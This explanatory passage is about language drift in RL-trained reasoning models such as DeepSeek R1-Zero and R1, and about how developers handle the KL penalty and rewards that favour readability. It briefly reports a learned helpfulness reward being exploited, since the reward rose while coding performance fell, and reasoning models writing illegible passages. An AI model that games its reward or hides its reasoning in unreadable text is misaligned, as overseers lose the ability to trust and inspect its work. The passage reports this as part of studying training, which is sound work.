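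None of this explains what pushes the language away from the start. It could be chance, as habits that happen to accompany correct answers get reinforced along with them. It could also be that mixing languages helps a little. DeepSeek's follow-up test gives some support to the second idea. For the next model, R1, it added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words)

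On a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency steadily declined without the language-consistency reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same with the reward, but coding got slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the weaker coding results because people prefer to read text in one language.

A list of random English words would earn the full language reward, so the reward stops R1 from mixing languages but doesn't require it to write sentences. R1 also started from thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which probably influenced its style more than the reward did.

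In the second stage of R1's training, DeepSeek added a learned reward for helpfulness. In one run, that reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so the company used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It also made the sampling less random in that stage, because the model otherwise wrote incoherent text.

Other models besides R1-Zero also drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies drift in models trained on checkable answers, setting aside cases caused by reward hacking. Its results suggest that the drift arises when such training covers new kinds of reasoning task. It also cites Jose (2025), who found that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible and apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning.

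### The penalty in current training

Developers now treat the penalty differently depending on what supplies the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a normal part of RLHF. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it a key ingredient of RLHF but describes a dispute over its use when answers are checkable. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training long reasoning, leaves it out. The argument is that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway, and that checking answers with a rule avoids using a reward model that can be gamed. *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, drops the penalty to encourage exploration and describes this as a common suggestion.

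That reasoning is sound for exploitation of a learned reward. But the penalty also kept the text ordinary, which a check on the final answer doesn't do. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a penalty but updates the reference model during training. This limits how quickly the language can change, but not how far it eventually moves from ordinary text.

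Readability then has to come from somewhere else, and developers mostly attend to the part of the output that users read. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model for R1 scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. Its safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the summary, but for harmful content rather than the quality of the prose.
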